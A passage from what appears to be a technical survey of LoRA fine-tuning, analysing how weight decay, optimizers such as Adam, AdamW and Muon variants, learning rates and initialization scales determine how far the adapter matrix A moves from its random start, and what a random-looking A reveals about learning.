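Weight decay changes A's direction once the gradients contribute to A. It shrinks A0 from the first step but shrinks each update only from the time of that update, so A0's share of A falls faster than it would without decay. Under noise drift at a constant learning rate, decay multiplies the squared size of R relative to the surviving part of A0 by (eˣ − 1)/x, where x = 2ηλT. The next table gives the resulting cosine between A and A0 at width 4,096 and a learning rate of 0.0002, assuming full-size steps with random signs.

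| Steps | No decay | λ = 0.01 | λ = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.82 | 0.82 | 0.82 |
| 10,000 | 0.41 | 0.41 | 0.38 |
| 100,000 | 0.14 | 0.13 | 0.04 |

Weight decay barely changes A's direction until ηλT is a sizeable fraction of 1. By then, noise drift has usually rotated A far from its initial direction.

### Decay against noise drift

Noise drift makes A's entries larger and decay makes them smaller. Kosson and colleagues work out where the two balance for AdamW when noise dominates the gradients. Each step multiplies an entry's average squared size by about 1 − 2ηλ, and the random update adds η². The loss and the gain are equal when the entry's root-mean-square size is

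√(η/(2λ))

For a learning rate of 0.0001 and a decay coefficient of 0.01 this is 0.071, about eight times the standard deviation of A0's entries at width 4,096. Under these assumptions A's norm grows, despite the decay. (If the steps all had the same sign, the limit would be 1/λ, or 100, which no LoRA run would approach.)

A shrinks under full-size noise only if λ exceeds η divided by twice the variance of A0's entries. With PEFT's default initialization, this threshold is 3nη/2. The thresholds below are calculated from this formula, not measured.

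| Learning rate | n = 1,024 | n = 4,096 | n = 16,384 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.00001 | 0.015 | 0.061 | 0.25 |
| 0.0001 | 0.15 | 0.61 | 2.5 |
| 0.0002 | 0.31 | 1.2 | 4.9 |
| 0.001 | 1.5 | 6.1 | 25 |

Typical weight decay coefficients of 0.01 to 0.1 are below most of these values. Ordinary decay and full-size noise therefore don't easily explain a trained A whose norm has fallen well below that of A0, so something else in the run may have contributed.

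One candidate is Adam's epsilon, which shortens Adam's steps but doesn't affect decay. If epsilon cuts the steps to a tenth, the noise adds only a hundredth as much to A's squared size. At width 4,096 and a learning rate of 0.0001, the weight decay needed to shrink A then falls from 0.61 to about 0.006, so PyTorch's default of 0.01 would be enough. The shrinkage would still be slow, since decay at these settings removes only 1% of A0 over 10,000 steps.

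The threshold determines whether A's norm grows or shrinks from the start of the run, but the norm takes far longer to reach equilibrium. The gap between A's squared norm and its equilibrium value closes with a time constant of 1/(2ηλ), which is 500,000 steps for a learning rate η of 0.0001 and a weight decay coefficient λ of 0.01. After 10,000 steps of noise drift, A's norm would be 1.48 times its starting value with decay and 1.49 times without it.

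Kosson and colleagues saw weights reach equilibrium early in long training runs, such as GPT-2 pretraining, which originally took about 600,000 steps. In a smaller translation experiment, weight decay was too weak for the weights to reach equilibrium. LoRA runs usually resemble the translation experiment. Even in runs that reached equilibrium, the weights left it near the end, because the equilibrium size shrinks with the learning rate and the weights could not decay fast enough to keep up.

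The calculation also assumes that the gradients don't depend on A's current value. But A's length affects the model's output, so the gradients may lengthen or shorten A on average. Kosson and colleagues treat this effect as extra decay, positive or negative, in their analysis of gradient descent with momentum.

LoRA's gradients suggest that the extra decay is negative at first. If each entry of A is multiplied by its gradient, the sum of the products equals the same sum for B, because both are s times the sum of the products of matching entries of BA and G. Plain gradient descent therefore increases A's norm whenever it increases B's, and B's norm can only grow at first because B starts at zero. Adam rescales each entry separately, so the equality is no longer exact, but the loss gradient may well work against decay early in a run.

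### An L2 penalty inside Adam

PyTorch's Adam adds the term λθ to the gradient. This term is called an L2 penalty because it is the gradient of λ/2 times the squared length of the weights. Under plain gradient descent, adding it is equivalent to multiplying the weights by (1 − ηλ) at each step. Under Adam, it can have a very different effect, and LoRA's A is close to the worst case.

At the first step A's loss gradient is zero, so A's only gradient comes from the L2 penalty. With λ = 0.01, the penalty gradient for an entry of typical size, 0.0090, is 0.00009, or 9,000 times Adam's usual epsilon. Adam divides this gradient by the gradient's own magnitude, so the normalised step is almost exactly 1, and the entry moves a full learning rate towards zero. At a learning rate of 0.0002, that is about 11,000 times as far as AdamW's decay would move it.

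The coefficient λ also cancels. A penalty a hundred times weaker would move A just as far on this step, because its gradient would still be about 90 times Adam's epsilon.

To see how much the penalty could shrink an entry of A, suppose the entry starts at 0.0090 and receives no other gradient. Iterating Adam's formulas with the usual constants and a learning rate of 0.0002 gives approximately the following.

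| Steps | Size of the entry relative to its start |
|---|---|
| 10 | 78% |
| 25 | 47% |
| 50 | 12% |
| 75 | under 1% |

The largest entries, at 0.0156, take nearly twice as long. AdamW with λ = 0.01 would leave more than 99.9% of every entry after 75 steps.

In a real run A's loss gradient is zero only at the first step, so the outcome depends on how quickly that gradient overtakes the penalty. With entries of G around 0.00001, rank 16 and alpha 32, A's loss gradient just after B's first step is about 2.6 × 10⁻⁷, about 350 times smaller than the penalty. A would then shrink at first much as in the table. Even after the shrinking stopped, Adam's average of squared gradients would retain the large penalty gradients for around a thousand steps, so later loss gradients would produce only small updates to A. B's loss gradient would also shrink, because it contains A as a factor. If both matrices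 ended up near zero, training would stall close to the base model.

Suppose the training software sums the loss over 8,000 tokens instead of averaging it. A's loss gradient is then about 0.002, the penalty is only 4% of that gradient, and A hardly shrinks after the first step. The same value of λ could therefore erase A0 in one setup and barely affect it in another.

Kosson and colleagues reach a similar conclusion about ordinary networks. Under Adam with an L2 penalty, the equilibrium size of the weights and the speed at which they turn depend on gradient size, but under AdamW they do not. When they trained a ResNet-18 image classifier with the penalty, the average rotation per step differed between layers by a factor of about 30. With AdamW, the layers turned at similar speeds and validation accuracy was about half a percentage point higher. They did not test LoRA, where A's zero initial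 gradient makes the contrast sharper.

Decoupled decay shrinks every entry of A by the same proportion, whereas an L2 penalty, when it dominates, would at first shrink every entry by the same amount, so small entries would reach zero first and A's direction would change. If entries stopped at zero, then by the time the largest had lost half its size, A's norm would be 35% of its starting value and its cosine with A0 would be 0.88. An auditor who finds an A this small should check whether the training script used Adam or AdamW before drawing conclusions about learning.

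### Does decay reduce A0's effect on the output?

It seems natural that shrinking A0 would also shrink its effect on the model. Liao and Yu show that this need not follow. Inserting their expression for A into the adapter's output for an input x gives

sBAx = sΓBA0x − sBRx

The first term is the part that passes through A0. Decay reduces Γ, but it also changes B, which is in the same term. B is a sum of steps, and decay shrinks the early ones more than the late ones. Suppose an early step of B and a late one contribute v and −v to the output through A0. Without decay, they cancel and A0 has no effect. If decay reduces the early contribution to 0.82v, as a coefficient of 0.1 does over 10,000 steps at a learning rate of 0.0002, a contribution of −0.18v remains. Γ then shrinks this remainder a little but does not remove it, so A0 now has an effect.

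This is a deliberately simple counterexample to a general rule. Liao and Yu also derive a formula for the case where the steps of A and B build up without much cancellation. B's decay then affects both parts of the output equally, so only A's decay changes the balance between them. At a constant learning rate, the formula implies that decay multiplies the size of the part through A0, relative to the part through A's updates, by x/(eˣ − 1), where x is now ηλT. At a learning rate of 0.0002, this factor is 0.99 for a decay coefficient of 0.01 and 0.90 for 0.1 over 10,000 steps, and 0.31 for 0.1 over 100,000 steps. For most runs, decay would therefore make only a small difference to how much of the output passes through A0.

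Liao and Yu set weight decay to zero in all their Llama runs, so their measurements cannot test this. Decay therefore played no part in the dominance of A0 that they found in those runs.

### What separate decay does to BA

AdamW decays A and B separately, but the model uses only their product, BA. *Approximate Muon with low-rank adapters* (Anson, Houghton and Milsom, 2026) shows that multiplying each matrix by (1 − ηλ) multiplies the existing product by (1 − ηλ)², or about 1 − 2ηλ. The adapter's correction to the model therefore decays twice as fast as either matrix. With a decay coefficient λ of 0.1, a learning rate η of 0.0002 and 10,000 steps, 82% of A0 survives in A, but only 67% of whatever BA contained at the start of that period remains.

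Weight decay also pulls towards a different point in LoRA than in full fine-tuning. In full fine-tuning, AdamW pulls the whole weight matrix W towards zero, which erodes what the model learned in pretraining. A coefficient of 0.1 at a learning rate of 0.00002 would shrink the pretrained weights by about 2% over 10,000 steps. In LoRA, the pretrained weights W0 are frozen and decay acts only on the adapter, so pulling BA towards zero pulls W towards W0. This resembles penalising the distance between the fine-tuned and pretrained weights more than it resembles ordinary weight decay. If someone merges the adapter into W0 and starts a new one, decay then pulls towards the merged weights.

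The doubled rate matters to people who want LoRA to imitate full-size training with the same settings. Cesista, Simal and colleagues (2026), in *LoRA-Muon*, proposed a correction called split weight decay, which Anson and colleagues adopt. Let k = √(1 − ηλ), and let U_A and U_B be the optimizer's steps for the two matrices. The update is

A ← kA − (η/k)U_A

B ← kB − (η/k)U_B

and multiplying the new matrices gives

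new BA = (1 − ηλ)BA − η(U_B A + BU_A) + (η²/k²)U_B U_A

The first term is the decay that full-size training would apply. In the second term, dividing the steps by k cancels the multiplication by k, so decay does not weaken the new updates. The last term is an error that becomes negligible as the learning rate falls.

Both papers use this rule with variants of Muon, an optimizer that makes the singular values of each update equal, but the algebra holds for any steps U_A and U_B, including Adam's. Under the rule, A decays at half the usual rate. After 100,000 steps at a learning rate of 0.0002 and a weight decay coefficient of 0.1, split decay would leave 37% of A0 instead of 14%.

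In shorter runs, the choice between the two rules makes almost no difference. Anson and colleagues used a weight decay coefficient of 0.01 throughout. In one experiment, they trained a small language model from scratch by training a series of adapters and merging each into the model after 500 steps. At a learning rate of 0.001, switching rules would change BA by at most half a percent between merges.

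### Where decay would eventually lead

Decay barely changes A in a typical run, but its long-run effect is well understood for plain gradient descent, where decaying both matrices amounts to adding λ/2 × (‖A‖² + ‖B‖²) to the loss. *LoRA Training Provably Converges to a Low-Rank Global Minimum* (Kim, Kim and Ryu, 2025) uses a known result to restate this penalty in terms of the product BA. Many pairs of A and B have the same product, and the smallest penalty among them is λ times the nuclear norm of BA (the sum of its singular values). Minimising the penalised loss over A and B is therefore the same as minimising the original loss plus λ times the nuclear norm of the update, with the update's rank capped at r.

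A penalty on the sum of singular values tends to set the weaker ones to exactly zero. On SST-2, a task of classifying sentences by sentiment, Kim and colleagues found that the highest rank of the solution in any layer fell from 749 without decay to 107 at λ = 0.001, 3 at 0.01 and 1 at 0.1. On CIFAR-100, a set of small images in 100 classes, it fell from 752 to 12 at 0.001 and to 1 at 0.005.

They also use decay to help explain why LoRA training usually works. Under their assumptions, any bad local minimum has high rank and large magnitude, while the good solutions have low rank and small magnitude. Starting with B at zero and decaying both matrices keeps training near the good solutions. They say that training that ends at a bad minimum fails "loudly", because the size and rank of the update would reveal the failure.

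For A, the consequences at such a minimum are striking. The gradient of the penalised loss is zero there, so

A = −(s/λ)BᵀG

and nothing of A0 remains. Every row of A is a combination of the rows of G, which are themselves built from the layer's inputs. A and B also have the same singular values. If the solution has rank 3, a rank-16 A has thirteen singular values of zero, where A0 had sixteen between 0.54 and 0.61. No one would mistake this matrix for a random one.

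LoRA runs do not normally get close to this minimum. In directions where the loss gradient is zero, only decay shrinks A0, and reducing it to 5% of its initial size takes about 3/(ηλ) steps. That is 1.5 million steps with a learning rate η of 0.0002 and a decay coefficient λ of 0.01. AdamW would not reach the same minimum even with enough steps, because its decay is not the gradient of a penalty that Adam then minimises. The low-rank result is therefore a poor guide to what A looks like after a few thousand steps of AdamW, and a random-looking A after such a run does not contradict it.

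### Shrinking A on purpose

If ordinary weight decay is too slow to remove A0, a method can shrink A directly. Wu and colleagues' Stable-LoRA does this early in training. They argue that A0 is needed at the start but is a hindrance afterwards, because it makes the output much more sensitive to updates to B than to updates to A.

Before each update, the method compares ‖A‖/n with ‖B‖/d, where n and d are the numbers of inputs and outputs of the layer. If ‖A‖/n is larger, the method multiplies A by (1 − ρ), with a shrink rate ρ between 0.0005 and 0.005. The first time ‖A‖/n is no larger than ‖B‖/d, the shrinking stops permanently. AdamW's own updates and weight decay continue as usual.

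Wu and colleagues stress that, unlike weight decay, the shrinking applies only to A, ends partway through training, and has a rate that does not depend on the learning rate. This independence from the learning rate makes it far stronger than weight decay. At a learning rate of 0.0002, a shrink rate ρ of 0.001 removes as much per step as a decay coefficient of 5 would. The full range of ρ corresponds to coefficients from 2.5 to 25, all above 1.2, the threshold at which decay overcomes full-size noise at width 4,096.

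How much of A0 this removes depends on how fast B grows. Take a layer with 4,096 inputs and outputs, a constant learning rate of 0.0002 and ρ = 0.001. If B's steps keep the same sign while A's vary at random, the shrinking stops when the norms meet after about 45 steps, leaving 96% of A0. If the steps of both matrices vary at random, the shrinking continues for about 800 steps and leaves 45% of A0. In the second case, the cosine between A and A0 is 0.71 when the shrinking stops, compared with 0.85 after the same number of steps without shrinking. These figures are calculated from the drift formulas. Wu and colleagues do not report the cosine.

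They do report accuracy. The table gives the average over five multiple-choice question-answering datasets, using their standard 1,000-step recipe for each.

| Model | AdamW | Stable-LoRA |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2, 0.5 billion parameters | 61.94% | 64.01% |
| Llama 3.2, 1 billion | 71.90% | 72.52% |
| Qwen2, 1.5 billion | 81.11% | 81.95% |
| Llama 3.2, 3 billion | 83.53% | 84.03% |

Stable-LoRA was ahead in all twenty combinations of model and dataset. On school mathematics problems, it was ahead by 0.6 to 1.3 percentage points after 1,000 to 5,000 steps. The extra computation lengthened training by 0.6%.

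The gains are small relative to the uncertainty. The largest, 4 points, is 20 questions on a 500-question test. The mathematics gains are 8 to 17 problems out of 1,319. Each figure is the best of three runs, and Stable-LoRA's figures are also the best of four shrink rates, which gives it more chances at a lucky result. The datasets had no validation sets, so the tuning presumably used the test questions.

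Another of their experiments used a fixed shrink rate of 0.0005, which largely removes the advantage of choosing among rates. On a combined dataset of about 24,000 questions, this rate beat AdamW in all four models, by 0.3 to 0.9 points. A small real benefit is therefore more likely than not, at least when the adapters cover only the query and value projections. With adapters on every projection in the attention and feed-forward layers, the gain on the same dataset was 0.1 to 0.4 points.

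Wu and colleagues attribute the benefit to removing A0's influence, but it may also come from an effect on B's learning rate. As A shrinks, each later step of B changes the output less, which acts like an additional learning-rate schedule for B. They tuned the learning rate and scaling factor for AdamW too, but neither setting can reproduce a change that happens during the run. Rescaling B's learning rate to match A's shrinkage, without shrinking A, would help separate the two explanations.

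## Optimizers and starting scales that change how far A moves

The same data can produce an A almost parallel to A0 or almost perpendicular to it, depending on A's learning rate, the size of A0 and the optimizer. Several published methods change one or more of these, usually to improve accuracy or stability. The papers mostly report loss and accuracy, so the displacements below are calculated from the update rules unless described as measured. The calculations assume full-size steps and no weight decay.

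### A smaller learning rate for A

LoRA+ gives B a larger learning rate than A. Hayou and colleagues derive this by requiring that the updates to A and the updates to B each change the layer's output by an amount that neither vanishes nor explodes as the layer's width n grows.

When training repeats a single token, A's steps line up with the input, so one step changes each of the r numbers that A produces by about n times A's learning rate, where n is the layer's width. To keep this change the same across widths, A's rate must be proportional to 1/n. B acts on those r numbers, whose size does not depend on the width, so B's rate can stay constant. A shared rate cannot work for both matrices, because B's updates become negligible in very wide layers if the rate shrinks like 1/n, and A's output grows without limit as n increases if the rate shrinks more slowly.

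Under this rule, A's learning rate shrinks faster with layer width n than the entries of A0, which shrink like 1/√n. A therefore stays closer to A0 in wider layers, whereas with a fixed learning rate it moves further relative to A0. The table shows how many steps coherent drift takes to match A0 in size, with PEFT's default initialization and a learning rate of 0.0001 at the smallest width.

| Width | Same rate at every width | Rate proportional to 1/n |
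|---|---|---|
| 1,024 | 180 | 180 |
| 4,096 | 90 | 360 |
| 16,384 | 45 | 720 |

In the right-hand column, A's response to the training input changes by the same amount per step at every width. So in a very wide layer trained this way, A's response to its inputs could change a lot while A itself stays almost identical to A0. This argument depends on how well A's steps align with the input, which Liao and Yu found to vary between layers in minibatch training.

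The theory gives a ratio proportional to n but not the constant of proportionality. In experiments, the best ratios were far smaller than n, at about 2 to 4 for Llama, and 4 to 8 for RoBERTa with the usual random A. When A started at zero and B at random, the best ratio for RoBERTa was about 16. For Llama-7B on an easy classification task, equal learning rates for A and B were close to the best.

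The ratio of B's learning rate to A's does not determine how far A moves. Someone who normally trains both matrices at 0.0002 could reach a ratio of 16 by raising B's rate to 0.0032, which leaves A's step size unchanged, or by lowering A's rate to 0.0000125, which makes A's steps 16 times smaller. With the lower rate, at width 4,096, A's change would take 720 steps instead of 45 to match the size of its starting values if the updates all pointed the same way, and about 520,000 instead of 2,000 if they were random. Readers can't tell which rate was changed from a model card that lists only "LoRA+, ratio 16".

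### A smaller A0

Liao and Yu's method, Init[A²], changes A's starting scale rather than the optimizer. It keeps B at zero but lowers the standard deviation of A0's entries from 1/√n to 1/n, which makes A0 64 times smaller at width n = 4,096. A's steps are therefore 64 times larger relative to A0, although they are no longer than before.

The table compares this start with others, including NoRA-init, which enlarges A0. The comparison uses width 4,096, rank 16 and a learning rate of 0.00001 for A, the value Liao and Yu used in most of their language-model experiments.

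| Start | Typical entry of A0 | Steps for coherent drift to equal A0 | Steps for noise drift to equal A0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Init[A²] | 0.00024 | 24 | 600 |
| PEFT's default | 0.0090 | 902 | 814,000 |
| Liao and Yu's standard start | 0.0156 | 1,560 | 2.4 million |
| NoRA-init | 0.25 | 25,000 | 625 million |

Their arithmetic runs last about 1,900 steps. Over that many steps at a constant learning rate, noise drift alone would leave the cosine between A and A0 at 1.00 with the standard start and 0.49 with Init[A²]. This qualitatively matches their measurements, in which most of the adapter's output passed through A0 with the standard start and through A's displacement from A0 with Init[A²].

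Liao and Yu wanted to make large learning rates for B safer. They held A's learning rate at 0.00001, raised B's from that value to 4,000 times as high, and multiplied A0 by factors from 0.25 to 8. When B's rate was 2,000 times A's, Llama 3-8B's accuracy on arithmetic with the standard initialization fell from 71.9% to 1.8% as the factor rose from 0.5 to 8. With Init[A²], accuracy stayed between 77.7% and 79.3% for every factor. Most of these sweeps used one run per setting, but a difference this large is unlikely to be noise.

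Another experiment on the same model varied the scaling factor s, with B's learning rate at 0.002. The standard initialization peaked at 76.4% at s = 3 and fell to 72.0% at s = 12, while Init[A²] reached 77.5% at s = 10 and was still at 77.3% at s = 12.

Much of this advantage probably comes from the effect of A0's size on B. If A were frozen, then under Adam, making A0 64 times smaller would have the same effect on BA as making B's learning rate 64 times smaller. Init[A²] therefore protects against too high a learning rate for B. When Liao and Yu tuned B's learning rate separately for each start, the gap at s = 12 shrank from 5.4 points to 1.3.

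The comparison at s = 1 is the most useful for interpreting A because both starting scales gave nearly the same accuracy, averaging 76.35% and 76.42% over five runs each. If A moved equally far in both cases, its displacement relative to the size of A0 differed by a factor of 64 despite the similar accuracy.

Liao and Yu tried an even smaller A0 on Llama 3.2-1B, with a standard deviation of 1/n² multiplied by factors from 4 to 16. With a factor of 4 and a width of 2,048, A0's entries are about one millionth in size, so a single full step of 0.00001 is ten times larger than A0. Accuracy was still about 61–62% when B's learning rate was high enough, but only about 30% when A and B had the same rate, because B's steps have little effect while A is tiny. In such cases, the random start does little more than let B begin training.

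### A larger A0, or one that is not random

Kang and colleagues' method, NoRA, instead makes A larger by dividing each column by its length before using it. A column holds the r weights attached to one input, and with PEFT's default initialization its length is about 0.036 at rank 16 and width 4,096. Setting that length to 1 makes A about 28 times larger. NoRA normalizes the columns throughout training, while NoRA-init does so once, at the start, and then trains A in the usual way.

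With NoRA-init, A barely moves relative to its starting value, A0, in an ordinary run. At a learning rate of 0.0002, 1,000 steps of random drift would move A by 2.5% of the size of A0. Even if every update pushed in the same direction, A would take 1,250 steps to move by the full size of A0.

Full NoRA is less predictable. The optimizer updates a stored copy of A whose columns can have any length, but the layer uses only their directions. If the stored columns start at PEFT's usual length, Adam turns them about as fast as in ordinary LoRA. If they start at length 1, it turns them 28 times more slowly. Weight decay has no direct effect on the A that the layer uses, but it shortens the stored columns, so later steps turn them further.

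The overall size of the A that the layer uses never changes, so the relative displacement D follows from the cosine:

D² = 2(1 − cosine)

A study of NoRA adapters therefore cannot use a steady norm as evidence that A hardly moved.

Kang and colleagues say normalising at the start gives most of the benefit, because A0 sets how quickly the adapter learns from each input while B is small. In support of this, MiSS, a related method that keeps A fixed, averaged 42.7% on their mathematics and code tests, against 42.4% for NoRA-init.

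Shrinking A0 64-fold and enlarging it 28-fold can both improve results. The simplest explanation is that A0's size changes B's effective learning rate, and that the two methods correct opposite problems. Liao and Yu's gains were largest when B's learning rate was very high, while Kang and colleagues argue that the usual A0 makes the adapter learn much more slowly than full fine-tuning. We therefore can't tell from an improvement in accuracy whether a method kept A closer to its starting value or moved it further away.

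A0 also doesn't have to look random. One version of NoRA-init starts A as a row of identity matrices, so an A that barely moves would look highly structured because of its initialization, not its training. EVA builds A0 from the main directions of the layer's input activations, so A contains information about data before training begins, and staying close to A0 would preserve that information.

Liao and Yu shrank EVA's A0 without changing its directions, and accuracy at a learning-rate ratio of 4,000 rose from 5.1% to 77.2%. Shrinking an A0 with random perpendicular rows raised accuracy from 2.5% to 77.7%. Each figure is from a single run, but together they suggest that the size of A0, rather than its directions, caused the failures.

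### Optimizers that act on whole matrices

Adam rescales each gradient entry separately. Muon instead takes the averaged gradient of a whole matrix and sets all its nonzero singular values to 1, keeping the singular directions. The simplest way to use Muon with LoRA is to apply it to A and B separately.

Under Adam, purely random gradients give steps of only about 0.23 of the learning rate. Muon rescales the averaged gradient itself, so its steps stay full-size even when the gradients are pure noise. With momentum of 0.9, neighbouring steps are still strongly correlated, so by the calculation used for Adam's noise drift, Muon would carry A about 4.4 times as far as independent steps of the same length. A large displacement is therefore weaker evidence of a consistent gradient under Muon than under Adam.

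Ghosh, Parshakova and Gower (2026), in *PoLoRA*, combine a Muon-like direction with a rule for the size of the step. The direction accounts for how changes to A and B affect the product BA, and for estimates of how sensitive the loss is to each input and output. Both matrices then move by the same distance in spectral norm:

ρ = η / (‖A‖₂ + ‖B‖₂)

where ‖·‖₂ is the spectral norm. A does not move until B is nonzero. For a layer of Llama-3.2-1B with 2,048 inputs, rank 256 and PEFT's default initialization, ‖A0‖₂ is about 0.78. At PoLoRA's best learning rate of 0.01, the first update to A is at most about 2% of A0's size.

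Ghosh and colleagues measured the ratio of the spectral norms of B and A during training on mathematics data. It started at zero, rose and settled near 1 at all four ranks they tested, from 32 to 256. They did not subtract A0, but the ratio is still informative. B's norm is the distance it has moved. If A moved equally far in directions unrelated to A0, the ratio would be

D / √(1 + D²)

which is 0.71 when A's displacement equals A0 and 0.95 when it is three times as large. A ratio near 1 therefore suggests that A left its starting value far behind. A could instead have stayed near A0 while B grew to the same size, but it would be a coincidence for B to stop growing at just that point at every rank.

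Product-aware versions of Muon without PoLoRA's step-size rule can move A much faster. Ghosh and colleagues call their common core Product Muon. It limits the effect of each matrix's update on the product, by requiring

‖BΔA‖₂ ≤ η/2 and ‖ΔB A‖₂ ≤ η/2

where ΔA and ΔB are the updates. The limit on BΔA allows very large updates to A when B is small. A0's singular values are about 0.58 under PEFT's default, so B's first update has singular values of about η/(2 × 0.58), or 0.87η. A's first update can then have singular values of η/(2 × 0.87η), or 0.58. The learning rate cancels, and A moves by its own size in a single step. If the update is unrelated to A0, the cosine between A and A0 drops to 0.71 immediately, compared with 2% movement in the PoLoRA example.

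Real implementations would usually reduce this effect by adding a small constant to BᵀB before inverting it, which limits the step while B is tiny. Ghosh and colleagues warn that small singular values in either matrix can make Product Muon's updates large enough to destabilise training, so they control the step size separately.

The same calculation applies to several methods designed so that their result doesn't depend on how BA is split into factors. Ghosh and colleagues show that LoRA-RITE, an Adam-like optimizer of this kind, reduces to Product Muon without its memory of past gradients, up to the choice of step size. They show the same for LoRA-Muon, the method from Cesista and colleagues that introduced split weight decay. The full LoRA-RITE also keeps running averages and adds a correction to them, so its first update to A could be smaller than in this simplified version.

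For these methods, displacement is a poor measure of what training did to the model, and the overlap between the row spaces of the starting and trained matrices is safer. Suppose one run starts from A0 and another from CA0, where C is an invertible r × r matrix. These methods produce the same BA in both runs, but the first ends with A and the second with CA. The relative displacements can therefore differ even though the two models behave identically, while the row-space overlap is the same in both runs.

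Anson and colleagues avoid the problem of a tiny B by starting with A at zero and B as a random matrix with perpendicular columns of length 1. They do this for their own optimizer, sMuon, and for Riemannion, an earlier method that treats the set of low-rank matrices as a curved surface. The trained A then comes entirely from updates. Their AdamW, per-factor Muon and LoRA-Muon runs use the usual start, in which A is random. Comparing A across these optimizers would therefore mix the effect of the optimizer with the effect of which matrix started random.

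### The learning rates people use

Hayou and colleagues describe learning rates on the order of 0.0001 as the common choice for LoRA, but the best rate can be considerably higher. Liao and Yu trained adapters on a mathematics benchmark with equal rates for A and B, and the table gives their average accuracy with the standard initialization. The last column is calculated for width 4,096, assuming 1,875 steps of noise drift at a constant rate.

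| Learning rate | Accuracy | Cosine between A and A0 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.00001 | 34.7% | 1.00 |
| 0.0001 | 48.3% | 0.96 |
| 0.0003 | 57.8% | 0.77 |
| 0.001 | 62.2% | 0.34 |
| 0.003 | 60.7% | 0.12 |
| 0.008 | 2.4% | 0.05 |

A would stay close to A0 at the usual learning rate of 0.0001, but at the rate that gave the best accuracy, noise alone would have replaced most of A0. A study that compared A with A0 at a low learning rate could therefore find A nearly unchanged and miss the larger change in a well-tuned run.

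How far A moves matters more now that researchers are tuning plain LoRA more carefully. *Learning Rate Matters*, a 2026 study by Lee and colleagues that Liao and Yu cite, found that plain LoRA can compete with many of its proposed variants after a broad enough search over learning rates. If that search leads to a higher rate, A ends up further from its initial value, A0.

Rank can affect A indirectly through the learning-rate search. With alpha fixed, as in the Thinking Machines runs, the best learning rate hardly depends on rank. Ghosh and colleagues instead set alpha equal to the rank, and Adam's best learning rate differed between ranks 32 and 256. In a comparison of tuned adapters, how far A moves could therefore vary with rank just because each rank used a different learning rate.

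## What a random-looking A does and does not show about learned behaviour

If A is close to a random matrix, it is not safe to infer that training put little information into it. Nor is it safe to infer from a lack of information that A matters little to the model's behaviour, or to conclude from this that an inspector can read B and ignore A. The last step is the least safe. Zhu and colleagues go part of the way towards it when they conclude from their similarity plots that B is "predominantly responsible for learning".

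### Small changes that matter and large ones that don't

A barely visible change in A's weights can dominate its output if the change lines up with the input. For example, with 4,096 inputs of size 1, moving every entry of a row by 0.001 to match the sign of its input shifts an output of about 0.58 by 4.1. That change alone leaves the cosine between the row and its starting value at 0.99.

This is the largest shift that changes of 0.001 can produce for an input of this length. Real training mixes many inputs and would usually produce a smaller shift. Even this extreme case might not be visible in A's singular values. The change to the row has a size of 0.064, less than half the size needed to distinguish it from noise at rank 16. If all sixteen rows changed in the same way, the largest singular value would be about 0.64, compared with up to about 0.61 by chance alone.

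The effect of such a shift on the model depends on how common the input pattern is. If almost every input contains the pattern, the shift works like a constant added to the layer's output. If the pattern appears only with a certain phrase, the shift works like a switch that the phrase turns on, even though A0 is still almost intact.

Conversely, noise drift alone can produce a large displacement, so a large displacement does not by itself show learning. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2023) give an easily misread example in *LoRA-FA*, where they plotted the entries of A before and after ordinary LoRA training of Llama 3-8B. When A0 was uniform, the trained entries moved towards a Gaussian distribution, and were most clearly Gaussian in the MLP's down_proj layer. They conclude that A tends to evolve towards a Gaussian.

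The plots are good evidence that A moved, but noise alone would produce the same plots. The sum of many small random steps is roughly Gaussian, and adding it to uniformly distributed starting values blurs the distribution's sharp edges. Llama 3-8B's down_proj has 14,336 inputs, compared with 4,096 for the model's other projections, so PEFT's default initialization makes the starting entries of its A matrix about half as large. Drift at the same rate therefore hides their original distribution sooner.

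### Adapters that never train A

If A matters little, freezing it at A0 should lower performance only slightly. Zhu and colleagues tested this on RoBERTa-large with random matrices whose rows or columns were perpendicular. The table gives the average score over seven GLUE tasks.

| Matrices trained | Rank 8 | Rank 16 |
|---|---|---|
| A and B | 87.7 | not tested |
| B only | 87.4 | 87.5 |
| A only | 85.1 | 85.9 |

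With A initialized from a Kaiming-uniform distribution, training only B at rank 8 scored 87.2, the same as training both A and B. On Llama-2-7B, training only B at rank 64 scored 46.5% on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge. Ordinary LoRA at rank 32, which trains about as many weights, scored 44.8%.

Zhu and colleagues also report a case where training A helped a lot. They fine-tuned an image model for 20,000 steps on TerraIncognita, a set of wildlife photographs from camera traps. On new photographs from the training location, ordinary LoRA at rank 8 reached 87.3% accuracy, compared with 79.9% when A was frozen. Doubling the rank of the frozen-A adapter raised its accuracy only to 80.5%. Full fine-tuning reached 95.1%, so low-rank adapters struggled to fit this task. A frozen A may be enough only when the adapter has more capacity than the task needs.

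Zhang and colleagues freeze A mainly to save memory, because training then stores r numbers per token for each adapted layer instead of n. Their results look even better for freezing. At rank 64 with Llama 3-8B, LoRA-FA scored 75.3% on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, while ordinary LoRA scored 71.3%. With Llama 2-7B, LoRA-FA scored 57.0% and ordinary LoRA scored 42.9%.

A gap of 14 points is more likely to come from a poorly tuned baseline than from freezing A. LoRA+, which trains both matrices and changes only the ratio of their learning rates, scored 51.5% in the same comparison. Besides freezing A, LoRA-FA multiplies B's gradient by (AAᵀ)⁻¹/s² to bring the change in W closer to that of full fine-tuning. But for a random A of rank 64 and width 4,096, this correction is close to multiplying by a constant, which Adam would cancel if applied after the correction.

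In *Frozen Factor or Spectral Band?*, Slimane Ali and Ngwe Pouth (2026) froze one LoRA matrix and trained the other. They built the frozen matrix from the singular vectors of W0 with either the largest or the smallest singular values, and tuned the learning rate separately for every configuration. They fine-tuned Llama-3.2-1B to rewrite the names in a sentence in a fixed format, and Qwen2.5-1.5B to answer science questions from OpenBookQA. The table gives accuracy for rank-2 adapters with only one matrix trained, and for an ordinary LoRA with about as many trainable weights as the A-only adapter.

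| Matrices trained | Format task | OpenBookQA |
|---|---|---|
| A and B | 80.1% | 55.0% |
| B only | 77.1–78.3% | 52.7–53.3% |
| A only | 57.9–65.0% | 42.6–44.7% |

Training B matters far more than training A here, and a control with a random frozen A supported this. But training both matrices scored about two points higher than training B alone, with fewer trainable weights. When Slimane Ali and Ngwe Pouth trained four times longer on OpenBookQA, one of the B-only adapters fell to 46.7% while ordinary LoRA stayed at 53.3%. They suspect overfitting but did not test for it.

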